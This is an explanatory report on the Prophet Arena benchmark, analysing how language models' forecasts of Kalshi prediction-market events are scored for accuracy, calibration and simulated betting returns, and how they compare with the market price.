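# Prophet Arena's published results on language models' forecasts and simulated betting returns

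## How Prophet Arena collects forecasts and scores them

Prophet Arena is a public benchmark that measures how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, forecast real events. Haifeng Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, runs it with his research group, the Strategic IntelliGence for Machine Agents (SIGMA) Lab. In *Can AI Predict the Future?*, Harvey (2025) reported on 27 August 2025 that the university had just released it. The main technical account is *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), submitted on 20 October 2025 and revised on 21 December.

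Prophet Arena tests models on events that have not happened yet so that they cannot have memorised the answers. Developers train models on nearly everything they can collect, so a fixed set of questions with known answers eventually ends up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. As Xu says in the University of Chicago's account of the project, "Unless you can bend time, you'll never overfit the future." News can still give an outcome away before a market formally closes, so the benchmark needs a separate timing rule.

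### From market to forecast

The questions come from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts about future events. A Yes contract pays a dollar if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 74 cents implies a chance of about 74%. An *event* is an overall question, such as who will win the 2025–26 NBA championship. A *market* is a single yes-or-no proposition within it, such as that the Boston Celtics will win. Only one team can win the championship, but in other events, such as which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025, several markets or none can resolve Yes. An event counts as resolved once all its markets have outcomes.

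Every day at midnight UTC the pipeline pulls 20 unresolved events from Kalshi, filtering for popularity (trading volume, liquidity and volatility), a spread of subjects and recurring formats. Yang and colleagues argue that using a market's questions reduces the bias that arises when researchers write their own, and provides clear rules for settling each one. But it also limits the benchmark to what Kalshi's customers like to trade. The October 2025 results rest on 1,367 resolved events. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Xu's group and collaborators, drew on 3,511 questions that the pipeline gathered between 1 August 2025 and 15 April 2026.

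For each event, the pipeline gives every model the same packet of information, made up of news and a snapshot of the market. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with web access, gathered the news by searching for ten recent, relevant sources and returning a link, an English title and a three-sentence summary for each. The market snapshot contains the last traded price and the current asking prices for Yes and No. The forecasting model is advised to consider the market data but not to rely on it alone. It must give a probability between 0 and 1 for every listed market, along with a short rationale that doesn't count towards the score.

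Every model receives the same packet, so differences in score reflect how models use evidence, not how well they search for it. Models do use the same evidence differently. Before a Club World Cup match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, market prices were roughly 74% for Madrid, 15% for a draw and 14% for Al Hilal. GPT-4o forecast 70%, 20% and 10%, citing Madrid's line-up problems and new coach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same ten summaries, forecast 79%, 13% and 8%, with more weight on the absence of Al Hilal's top scorer.

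The packet has two weaknesses that affect every score, and the first is that its news can be poor. Yang and colleagues compared two nearly identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart, and found that the search results improved forecasts on one and worsened them on the other. Some of the sources were automated price-prediction sites, one of which gave a range of about $83,000 to $122,000.

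The more serious weakness is that the packet contains the market price, so a model can match the market by repeating it. On a subset of 100 events, models that saw market data alone did only slightly worse on average than models that saw both prices and news. A score equal to the market's is therefore weak evidence of independent skill, and cases where a model improves on the price it was shown are more informative.

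The prompt's wording seems to matter little. When the team tried three rewritten prompts on those 100 events with five models, no model's Brier score (the accuracy measure defined below) changed by more than 0.01. Accuracy was clearly worse for all five models when the team instead asked for a plain Yes or No ten times and used the share of Yes answers as the probability.

### Repeated forecasts and the three-hour rule

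A model forecasts the same event several times as it approaches. Each new forecast falls halfway between the previous one and the closing time. If $\tau$ is the closing time and $t_k$ the time of forecast $k$, then

$$t_{k+1} = \frac{t_k + \tau}{2},$$

so the remaining time halves at every step. A first forecast eight days before closing leads to others at four days, two days, one day, twelve hours and so on, until a minimum gap stops the sequence. The pipeline fetches fresh news and prices each time.

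The published evaluation excludes forecasts made within three hours of resolution. By then, accuracy depends mostly on having the latest information. Some sports markets stay open during the match, so traders can watch the score change while a model has only the summaries in its packet. Yang and colleagues argue that these forecasts are a poor test of how well a model weighs evidence, which is fair given what they want to measure. But the rule also removes the period when the market has its clearest advantage over the models, so any comparison between the two applies only to longer lead times. Gu and colleagues applied the same cut-off to trading in a small live test in spring 2026.

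### The market baseline

Alongside the models, Prophet Arena includes an artificial forecaster called the market baseline, whose probability for each market always matches the one implied by current contract prices. If Yes costs 80 cents and No costs 20, the baseline probability is 80%. Fees can push the sum of the two prices slightly above a dollar, in which case the team rescales them. At 82 and 20 cents, for instance, the baseline probability would be 82/102, or about 80%.

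Prophet Arena uses the market price as a baseline because a raw score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. An event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled on the last afternoon, so a forecaster that makes most of its forecasts late will get a better raw score for that reason alone. Comparing each forecast with the market price at the same moment removes much of this advantage.

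### Three measures of a forecast

Counting how often the outcome rated likelier happened is the simplest way to grade forecasts, but it ignores the probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 100%. Both favour Yes, so both are right 60% of the time and get the same score.

The **Brier score** can. It is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. For an event with $J$ markets, forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_J$ and outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_J$, the event's score $B$ and the model's overall score across $n$ events are

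$$B = \frac{(p_1-o_1)^2 + \dots + (p_J-o_J)^2}{J}, \qquad \text{overall score} = \frac{B_1 + \dots + B_n}{n} .$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example above, the forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24 and the forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.40. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

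GPT-4o's football forecast would have scored (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.05, if Madrid had won, and (0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01)/3, or 0.38, if the match had been a draw. Prophet Arena averages within each event first, then across the $n$ events, to keep an event with dozens of markets from counting more than one with two.

Forecasting 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is a convenient reference point but sometimes very easy to beat. In a 30-team championship, giving every team a one-in-thirty chance scores about 0.03 and requires no knowledge of the sport. Some displays show one minus the Brier score, so that 0.20 appears as 0.80 and higher is better.

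**Calibration error** measures whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the markets to which a model gives about 70%, about 70% should resolve Yes. The team sorts forecasts into ten bins by probability. In each bin $b$ they compare the average forecast $\bar p_b$ with the share of markets that resolved Yes, $\bar o_b$, and then weight the gap by the number of forecasts in the bin, $m_b$, out of $m$ in all:

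$$ECE = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{10} m_b\,\lvert \bar o_b - \bar p_b\rvert .$$

If forecasts in one bin average 75% and 65% of those markets resolve Yes, the gap is 0.10. If the bin holds a fifth of all forecasts, it adds 0.02 to the total. A lower total is again better. Unlike the Brier score, this formula pools all markets, so events with many markets carry more weight.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Take two markets with true chances of 90% and 10%. A forecaster who says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, because half of such markets resolve Yes, but has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who says 100% and 0% has a calibration error of 0.10 but a much better expected Brier score, also 0.10. Still, calibration can matter more than a lower Brier score for cautious decisions. Yang and colleagues point out that someone who takes a forecast of 100% at face value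 will stake everything on it, and lose it all if the forecast is wrong.

**Average return** turns forecasts into simulated bets. For each market, the rule puts one dollar on whichever side looks underpriced in the light of the forecast. With a forecast $p$ and prices $q^Y$ for Yes and $q^N$ for No, it buys Yes if

$$\frac{p}{q^Y} \ge \frac{1-p}{q^N}$$

and No otherwise. When the two prices add up to a dollar, this amounts to buying Yes whenever the forecast is at or above the price. A winning dollar pays back $1/q^Y$ or $1/q^N$, a losing one pays nothing, and the average over all markets is the score. The stake is included, so 1.00 is break-even, a level that no model reached in the October 2025 results. The simulation allows fractional contracts and assumes that a purchase does not move the price.

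A bet can pay off even when the model gives it less than a 50% chance of winning. The University of Chicago describes a match in which o3-mini, an OpenAI model, gave Toronto Football Club a 30% chance of winning while the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned about nine times the stake. A few long shots like this can move the average return a good deal, so it is a noisier measure than the other two.

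The market baseline's forecast equals the price by definition, so under this rule every one of its bets is a tie. The 2025 paper assigns ties to Yes in its main text but to No in an appendix. The tie rule hardly matters for a model, but taken literally, it decides every bet the baseline makes. The baseline's return then comes from buying the same side every time and does not measure the market's skill.

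Betting the whole dollar on one side is the best strategy only for someone who is indifferent to risk and trusts the forecast completely. Yang and colleagues also derive rules for more cautious bettors. The most cautious rule splits the dollar in proportion to the forecast, so a bettor with a 70% forecast for Yes puts 70 cents on Yes and 30 cents on No, whatever the prices.

### When accuracy and profit disagree

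A more accurate forecast can lose money where a less accurate one gains. In the team's example, the true chance of Yes is 60% and a Yes contract costs 50 cents. A forecaster who says 45% is closer to the truth but would bet on No and lose money on average, while one who says 90% would bet on Yes and make money on average.

| | Forecast of 45% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.6 × 0.55² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.2625 | 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.90² = 0.33 |
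| Side bought at 50 cents | No | Yes |
| Expected gain per contract | −10 cents | +10 cents |
| Expected payback per dollar | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The forecast of 45% is nearer to 60%, so it has the better Brier score. But it lies below the price when the truth lies above it, and the bet goes on the wrong side. The forecast of 90% is badly exaggerated and on the right side. (The paper scores this example as one minus the Brier score, which is why its text describes the 45% forecast as having the "higher" score.)

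Gu and colleagues later worked out the general relation. Suppose the bettor stakes more where the disagreement with the market is larger, buying $2(p-q)$ contracts at price $q$, with a negative number meaning No contracts. Before trading costs, the profit on outcome $o$ is then

$$2(p-q)(o-q) = \left[(q-o)^2-(p-o)^2\right] + (p-q)^2 .$$

The bracket is the forecaster's Brier advantage over the market, and the last term is the squared distance between forecast and price. For the forecast of 90%, the expected advantage is 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08, the squared distance is 0.16, and the profit is 0.08. A forecaster can thus profit with a worse Brier score than the market's if the squared distance is larger than the shortfall. A forecaster who beats the market's Brier score is guaranteed to profit, provided the stakes follow this pattern and trading costs stay small.

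Prophet Arena's average return uses equal stakes, so the guarantee does not carry over to it. For example, a forecaster might bet on six separate events, each with a single market at 50 cents. In five of them, the true chance is 60% and the forecast is 45%. In the sixth, both are 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.234, better than the market's 0.25. But with a dollar on each event, the expected average return is only 0.97, because the five small errors lose as much per dollar as large ones would, and the one excellent forecast gets no larger stake than the others.

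## Accuracy and calibration on 1,367 resolved events

Yang and colleagues based their main results on the 1,367 events that had resolved before 11 October 2025. These events contain 72,136 markets, or about 53 each on average. Sports make up 76% of the events, entertainment 8%, politics 7% and everything else 9%. The researchers scored 20 models in 23 entries, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear at more than one reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

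The models are from the 2025 generation, with a few older ones. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. By July 2026 Gu and colleagues were testing successors such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores below describe model performance as of autumn 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score (95% interval) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High (OpenAI) | 0.184 (± 0.006) | 0.042 |
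| Market baseline | 0.187 (± 0.006) | 0.069 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.188 (± 0.005) | 0.030 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.189 (± 0.005) | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.194 (± 0.006) | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.219 (± 0.008) | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.303 (± 0.018) | 0.165 |

GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting (GPT-5 High) is the only entry with a clearly lower Brier score than the market's. GPT-5 at its medium setting ties with the market to three decimal places, and the other 21 entries are less accurate. Of the 23 entries, 16 score between 0.184 and 0.201. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than always forecasting 50%, which would score 0.25.

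More reasoning improved scores only slightly. GPT-5 improved from 0.188 at its minimal reasoning setting to 0.184 at its highest, but its calibration error rose from 0.036 to 0.042. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.203 to 0.197 with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished far behind the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, which scored 0.201.

### GPT-5's lead over the market

GPT-5 High's lead over the market is 0.003, half the margin of error on either score. Yang and colleagues estimated the margins by bootstrapping. They resampled the events many times, allowing repeats, and rescored the forecaster on each sample. The margin is the distance from the original score that covers 95% of the new scores. GPT-5 High's interval runs from 0.178 to 0.190 and the market's from 0.181 to 0.193, so these figures don't establish that GPT-5 High was the better forecaster.

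They don't establish that the lead was luck either, because the team bootstrapped each forecaster separately. Much of the uncertainty in a score comes from which events happen to be in the sample. A surprise result in a football match worsens both GPT-5's score and the market's, but barely changes the gap between them. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two scores on each event and bootstraps those differences, which removes much of the uncertainty the scores share.

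How much this would help depends on the correlation $r$ between the two forecasters' scores across events. With a margin of 0.006 on each score, the margin on the difference is roughly

$$0.006 \times \sqrt{2(1-r)} .$$

That comes to 0.0085 if the scores are uncorrelated, 0.0038 if the correlation is 0.8 and 0.0027 if it is 0.9. GPT-5's lead would not be significant at a correlation of 0.8 but would be barely significant at 0.9. The true correlation is probably high, since GPT-5 received the market price as input.

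Gu and colleagues later made paired comparisons for newer models, using other events from Kalshi and a second exchange, Polymarket. They resampled whole events to avoid treating several forecasts of one event as independent evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the market price by 0.0033 (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0067), about the same margin as GPT-5 High's in 2025. Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the price, but two versions of GPT-5.5 with different prompts did not. These results show that a paired test can distinguish a gap this small from noise, but not whether GPT-5 really beat the market in 2025.

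### Why the market looks poorly calibrated

The market does much worse on calibration, with 18 of the 23 entries having a lower error than its 0.069. This is compatible with its good Brier score, because an error of 0.069 in every bin adds only 0.069², or about 0.005, to that score. The rest of the score depends on how well a forecaster separates likely outcomes from unlikely ones and on how uncertain the events were.

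The models differ most at extreme probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that the best-calibrated model, o3, and the worst-calibrated one were similar at middling probabilities, but when o3 gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, it was almost always right. Forecasts in those ranges are common, so they have a large effect on both measures.

The size of the market's disadvantage in calibration is uncertain because the team gives no margins of error, and calibration error can change substantially with the choice of events. On the 100-event subset that the team used for its smaller experiments, Grok-4's calibration error was 0.117, compared with 0.043 on the full dataset, and Llama 4 Scout's was 0.153, compared with 0.060.

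Part of the market's error may also come from how the baseline converts prices into probabilities. Suppose an outcome has a 1% chance, and the cheapest offers are 5 cents for Yes and 99 cents for No. After rescaling, the baseline probability is 5/104, or nearly 5%, even if no trader believes the chance is that high. Calibration error is calculated across all the markets together, and an event with dozens of candidates or teams contains many such long shots. The models receive the same prices but can give them less weight.

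### How much of the skill comes from the price

Since the models see the market price, the team tested how much they depend on it by varying the information they received on the 100-event subset. A summary of the version that Yang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives these averages across models:

| Information provided | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prices and news | 0.169 |
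| Prices only | 0.173 |
| News only | 0.191 |
| Neither | 0.235 |

With neither prices nor news, the models did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%. News alone improved the score by 0.044, so the models can turn written evidence into useful probabilities. Prices alone improved it by 0.062, and adding news to prices improved it by only another 0.004. Most of the accuracy in the main results is therefore available from the price alone. The news also made the models' scores more similar, and it helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment.

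Even the news-only condition probably overstates the models' independence from betting markets, because sports news often quotes odds. In the packet for the Real Madrid–Al Hilal match, at least two of the ten summaries described what the odds implied. A model that wasn't given Kalshi's prices could still learn from such a summary what other bettors thought.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the same difficulty. Its organisers ran baseline models twice on identical questions, with and without a market price in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses the results on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and higher is better. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Most Prophet Arena entries also score worse than the market price, though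 the gap is often within the margin of error.

Some models also reason from the packet better than others. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the models' written reasoning from 1 to 5 on several criteria. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining it into an argument and Gemini only 3.19. That gap is larger than the typical disagreement between graders, since human raters differed from the AI grader by about 0.4 points on average across 170 explanations. It is less clear whether better arguments caused GPT-5's better forecasts, because Claude Sonnet 4 itself scored only 2.93 for combining evidence and still had a slightly better Brier score than Gemini.

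### Caution near certainty and the effect of prompts

Models often give lower probabilities than the market when its price is near 100%. Yang and colleagues plotted forecasts against prices for markets that resolved Yes, and found that most models stayed close to the price but usually below it. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the market price was that high. GPT-5 and Grok-4 followed the market more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the price when it was between 50% and 60%, but it also stayed below the price at the top of the range.

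This caution worsens the Brier score slightly each time. If the outcome is Yes, a forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the score, while a forecast of 98% adds only 0.0004. Yang and colleagues attribute the caution to the news in the packet, but the plots can't identify the cause because they compare models with the market, not with the same models without news. Looking only at markets that resolved Yes also favours the better-informed forecaster, which will tend to give higher probabilities to things that then happen. Some of the apparent caution may therefore reflect weaker information.

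Another experiment pointed to a bias towards Yes. The team asked five models for the probability of Yes, asked separately for the probability of No, and averaged the first answer with one minus the second. This reduced calibration error for all of them except GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score improved from 0.173 to 0.165, but Llama 4 Scout's worsened from 0.196 to 0.203.

Rewording the prompt had a small effect on scores, but the gaps between forecasters are equally small. GPT-5 ranked first of the five models with the original prompt and with all three rewritten ones, so its top rank doesn't depend on one wording. However, its Brier score on the 100 events ranged from 0.159 to 0.165. That range is twice as large as its lead over the market in the main results, so a different prompt might have widened or erased that lead.

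### Early and late forecasts

Yang and colleagues also grouped forecasts by lead time and found that both the models and the market became more accurate as resolution approached. Several of the leading models beat the market at long lead times, but the market improved faster and was the most accurate close to resolution.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at drawing on broad background knowledge when there is little specific news, while traders react faster once news arrives. Thin trading could produce the same pattern. If few people have traded on an event a week ahead, its price may be inaccurate, and a model that receives this price could improve on it just by correcting the more obvious errors. The mix of events also changes with lead time, which may partly explain the change from early to late forecasts. A match whose market opens two days beforehand can't have a forecast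 from four days ahead, so the early forecasts include a larger share of slow-moving questions.

An overall score therefore depends on how many forecasts come from each stage. Under Prophet Arena's halving schedule, an event whose first forecast comes eight days before closing gets about half of its forecasts in the last day, even with the final three hours excluded. A benchmark that took one forecast per event a week before closing might well have ranked more models above the market.

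### Sports and other subjects

Three-quarters of the events came from sport, so the main results could mostly reflect skill at forecasting matches. Yang and colleagues checked this on a more balanced set of 152 events, a quarter of them from sport, using forecasts made by 10 September 2025. GPT-5 scored 0.128 and the market 0.149, so GPT-5's lead grew from 0.003 to 0.021.

Both scores are much lower than on the full dataset, most likely because the questions were easier, so the gap between them matters more than their levels. The gap suggests that GPT-5 had more of an advantage outside sport, where there may be fewer expert bettors to correct prices. But the balanced set has only 152 events, about a ninth of the full dataset. If scores vary as much between events as they do there, the margin of error on each would be roughly 0.018, and the two intervals would still overlap. The balanced set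 probably also contains more events that stay open for weeks, so some of GPT-5's larger advantage could come from longer lead times.

The ICLR 2026 version gives the same scores for the paper's five featured models and the market baseline, and Yang and colleagues draw the same conclusions in its abstract. The breakdown by subject changed, however. According to the summary of that version, Yang and colleagues now class 81% of the same 1,367 events as sports, and 5% each as entertainment and politics. They probably relabelled some events, since the number of events, the cut-off date and these scores all stayed the same. The new breakdown has only about 70 political events, down from about 95, which is a small sample for judging how well the models forecast politics.

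## Simulated bets against market prices

None of the 23 entries broke even. The benchmark's betting rule puts one dollar on one side of every market. In the October 2025 results, the best entry got back 98.2 cents per dollar and the worst 80.5 cents. Yang and colleagues report these average returns:

| Forecaster | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.982 (± 0.093) | 0.889 to 1.075 |
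| GPT-4o | 0.970 (± 0.104) | 0.866 to 1.074 |
| o3 | 0.959 (± 0.109) | 0.850 to 1.068 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.943 (± 0.042) | 0.901 to 0.985 |
| Market baseline | 0.899 (± 0.043) | 0.856 to 0.942 |
| Grok-4 | 0.864 (± 0.052) | 0.812 to 0.916 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.805 (± 0.040) | 0.765 to 0.845 |

Nine entries beat the market in the sense that they lost less than the market baseline, which lost 10.1 cents per dollar, but no entry made money.

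GPT-5 High's interval is entirely below 1.00, so its loss is unlikely to be due to bad luck. Opus 4.1's interval includes 1.00, which leaves room for a small profit. Six other entries' intervals also include 1.00, but all seven have margins of error of 0.09 or more, and one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, returned less than the baseline. Their intervals reach break-even mainly because their returns varied so much. Opus 4.1 may also have made fewer bets than most. The margin of error on its Brier score is three times Claude Sonnet 4's, which suggests that it forecast far fewer events.

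The differences from the baseline are also uncertain. No entry's interval is entirely above the baseline's interval, and only Llama 4 Scout's is entirely below it.

### The claim of promising returns

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues cite "promising market returns" as a sign of the models' forecasting ability. In the main text, they write that frontier proprietary models consistently outperform the baseline on returns. "Consistently" is wrong, because only two of the four proprietary models in the accompanying table, GPT-5 High and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the baseline. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.883) did worse. In the full results, 6 of the 17 proprietary entries and 3 of the 6 open-weight entries beat it. Yang and colleagues do acknowledge in the same passage that even GPT-5 loses money and that most models return less than 0.9.

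These counts understate the case for the claim because the rule requires a bet on every market. Suppose Yes costs 82 cents, No costs 20 cents and the model's forecast is 81%. At that forecast, the expected payout per dollar spent is 98.8 cents on Yes and 95 cents on No. A sensible trader would buy neither, but the rule requires buying Yes. Gu and colleagues later dealt with this by adding a no-bet zone, which in this example covers forecasts from 80% to 82%.

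Someone who has to bet on everything should expect to lose roughly the cost of trading. If the baseline's loss of 10.1 cents measures that cost, GPT-5 High recovered 4.4 cents of it by choosing better sides, and Opus 4.1 recovered 8.3 cents. That would mean the models found some mispriced contracts, and a bettor who could decline the other bets might have made a profit, but the 2025 paper doesn't test that. It is also doubtful that the baseline's loss fairly measures the cost of uninformed betting.

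### The baseline has no preferred side

Every bet the baseline makes is a tie. If the two prices are $q^Y$ and $q^N$ and they add up to $S$, its forecast is $p = q^Y/S$, and the two quantities that the betting rule compares are always equal:

$$\frac{p}{q^Y} = \frac{1-p}{q^N} = \frac{1}{S}.$$

The baseline always bought Yes or always bought No, depending on which of the paper's two tie rules applied. Rounding errors in the software could also decide some ties. The paper doesn't make clear which of these produced the 0.899.

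The choice wouldn't matter on average if the rescaled prices were accurate, since either side would then pay back $1/S$ per dollar, or 98 cents at prices of 82 and 20 cents. But it can matter a great deal for long shots. If an outcome has a 1% chance and the offers are 5 cents for Yes and 99 cents for No, a dollar on Yes pays back 20 cents on average and a dollar on No pays back the full dollar. The dataset contains many long shots, so the tie rule could substantially change the baseline's return and the number of entries that beat it.

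It is also unclear what the bettors paid. The pipeline records asking prices, and the main betting formula allows separate prices for Yes and No. In an appendix, however, Yang and colleagues assume that No costs exactly a dollar minus the price of Yes, which leaves no gap between the two sides. These versions give the baseline's loss different meanings:

- If the simulation used asking prices, the loss could be mostly trading costs. A payback of 0.899 would correspond to Yes and No prices that add up to about $1.11.
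- If it used rescaled prices, betting on accurate prices would break even on average. The loss would then have to come from mispricing on the side the baseline bought, or from bad luck. Real bettors would do worse than the published figures, because they would also pay the spread.

The paper also does not specify whether the simulation charges fees on top of these prices. The assumption that bets don't move prices is reasonable for one-dollar stakes, but the results provide little evidence about larger ones.

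### Why accurate models still lost

DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score but returned 0.884, more than Grok-4, which was among the most accurate models. When all stakes are equal, a forecast only determines which side to bet on, so forecasts of 0% and 45% earn the same at a price of 50 cents. Harvey reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave every outcome in an event a 0% chance and still made money when there was an upset.

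Good calibration didn't guarantee a profit either. o3 had the lowest calibration error of all the entries and still lost 4.1 cents per dollar. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated forecaster has the same average gain per contract on Yes bets as on No bets if its disagreements with the market are symmetric, meaning that its forecasts are above the market price as often, and by as much, as they are below it.

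The proof assumes that the price adds no information about the outcome once the forecast is known. If so, the forecaster would also make money before trading costs. With a forecast of 60% and a contract price of 50 cents, the outcome would happen 60% of the time, for an average gain of 10 cents. The models were only roughly calibrated, but the assumption about prices is more likely to be the problem. When a model's forecast is 60% and the market's is 50%, the true chance may well be closer to 50%, which would leave the model little or no edge to cover trading costs.

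### The Toronto FC bet

o3-mini's bet on Toronto Football Club, which the University of Chicago described, turned $1 into about $9 at a price of 11 cents. By o3-mini's own forecast of 30%, the bet was worth $2.73 on average, but it still had a 70% chance of paying nothing. One win is therefore weak evidence that 30% was a better estimate than 11%.

Suppose a model bets one dollar on Toronto and makes 99 other one-dollar bets that pay back 90 cents each on average. Its average return is 0.98 if Toronto wins and 0.89 if it doesn't. The difference from that single match is larger than the gap between the market baseline and Opus 4.1.

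One such win would matter much less among tens of thousands of bets, but many contracts are much longer shots than Toronto. For a contract whose price $q$ equals its true chance, the standard deviation of the payback on a one-dollar bet is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} .$$

If the market price equals the true probability, the standard deviation of the return on a $1 bet is 1.0 at a price of 50 cents, 2.8 at 11 cents and almost 10 at one cent. Bets on the same event tend to win or lose together, especially when a model forecasts the same market several times, so the number of independent bets is much smaller than the total. o3-mini, an early leader on returns, had an average return of 0.897 in the October results, just below the baseline.

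### The Sharpe ratio rewards volatile losses

Because returns vary so much, Yang and colleagues also report a Sharpe ratio, a standard measure in finance that divides the average gain by its volatility. Here the gain is measured against keeping the dollar, so for a return $R$ the ratio is

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{mean}(R) - 1}{\text{standard deviation}(R)} .$$

Dividing returns by their volatility favours steady gains over erratic ones, but if a strategy loses money, greater volatility improves its ranking by moving its negative ratio closer to zero. A bettor who loses 5 cents per dollar with a volatility of 1 has a ratio of −0.05. Another who loses 10 cents per dollar with a volatility of 5 has a ratio of −0.02 and ranks higher, despite larger losses and greater volatility.

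All the published ratios are negative. The last column below shows the volatility each ratio implies, which is the average loss divided by the ratio's absolute value.

| Forecaster | Average loss per dollar | Sharpe ratio | Rank of 24 | Implied volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.1 cents | −0.0131 | 1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 High | 5.7 cents | −0.0435 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.8 cents | −0.0763 | 14 | 0.2 |
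| Market baseline | 10.1 cents | −0.0897 | 18 | 1.1 |

Opus 4.1 had the smallest loss of any entry but ranks 14th by Sharpe ratio. The model o3 lost more than twice as much but ranks first, because its returns were apparently far more volatile. Seventeen entries beat the baseline on Sharpe ratio, compared with nine on average return.

The implied volatilities are rough because the average returns and Sharpe ratios don't fit together well. GPT-5 at its medium setting has an implied volatility of 5.2, four times that of GPT-5 High, yet the two models' average returns have almost the same margin of error. The paper defines average return across markets but calculates the Sharpe ratio across events, which may explain the mismatch. Yang and colleagues present the Sharpe ratio as a more stable way to compare models. Gu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later left the ratio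 out of their simulations because it would be "uninformative" when most models lose money.

### Different stakes and newer models

Gu and colleagues tested whether staking more on larger disagreements with the market would make accurate forecasts profitable. They used 94,453 forecasts by 18 newer models and prompt variants. The simulation used actual bid and ask prices but assumed that the bets didn't move them. With stakes proportional to the disagreement, the best version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 38.9% (95% interval 27.4% to 50.9%), Claude Fable 5 gained 29.0% (16.7% to 42.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 26.7% (14.4% to 41.4%). Six of the 18 had intervals entirely above zero.

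Most of that profit came from varying the size of the bets. Gu and colleagues also tried equal bets on every market, which is close to Prophet Arena's rule. The differences they report between the two methods imply that equal bets gained only about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% for Claude Fable 5 and 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those gains may be within the margin of error.

Three models from the 2025 results still lost money in the later paper, which used a larger set of Prophet Arena events. Even with the staking rule, out of three, that worked best for each model, Llama 4 Maverick lost 4.9%, DeepSeek-R1 lost 5.4% and Qwen3-235B lost 11.2%. With equal stakes in 2025, they had lost 9.6%, 11.6% and 10.2% respectively.

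The team also tested the method with real money, letting Google's Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It started with $200 and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%, so a handful of its 236 completed orders produced most of the profit. Fees came to $26.31, or 13% of the starting money. Gu and colleagues present the trial as a test of whether the method could work under real trading conditions, not as proof of a reliable profit.

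*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes another real-money test, a separate project called Prediction Arena, in which six models traded for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their funds on Kalshi.

### How many predictions a reliable result needs

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that trading profit is a poor measure of forecasting because it also depends on the timing and size of each bet. Their benchmark, Foresight Arena, subtracts the model's Brier score from the market's on the same questions, so a positive result means the model forecast more accurately than the market. They estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved predictions, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

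The estimate comes from the variance of this edge on a single prediction. If the true chance is $q$, the market price is $b$ and the forecast is $p$, the variance is

$$4q(1-q)(b-p)^2 .$$

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume a true chance of 50% and a typical disagreement of 15 percentage points. The number of predictions needed to distinguish an edge from zero is about 0.139 divided by the square of the edge, which gives about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01 and 5,600 for 0.005. In their own test between January and April 2026, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.5, had an edge of 0.0049 after about 350 predictions, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The formula assumes that predictions are independent, so Prophet Arena's 72,136 markets provide much less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would.

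Raw returns are noisier because a one-dollar bet carries its full risk even when the model's forecast is close to the market price. If a model's forecast is 51% and the contract costs 50 cents, the standard deviation of its Brier edge is 0.01, while the bet pays either $2 or nothing, with a standard deviation of $1. Such small gaps are common. Gu and colleagues found that 61% of forecasts by GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting were within five percentage points of the price.

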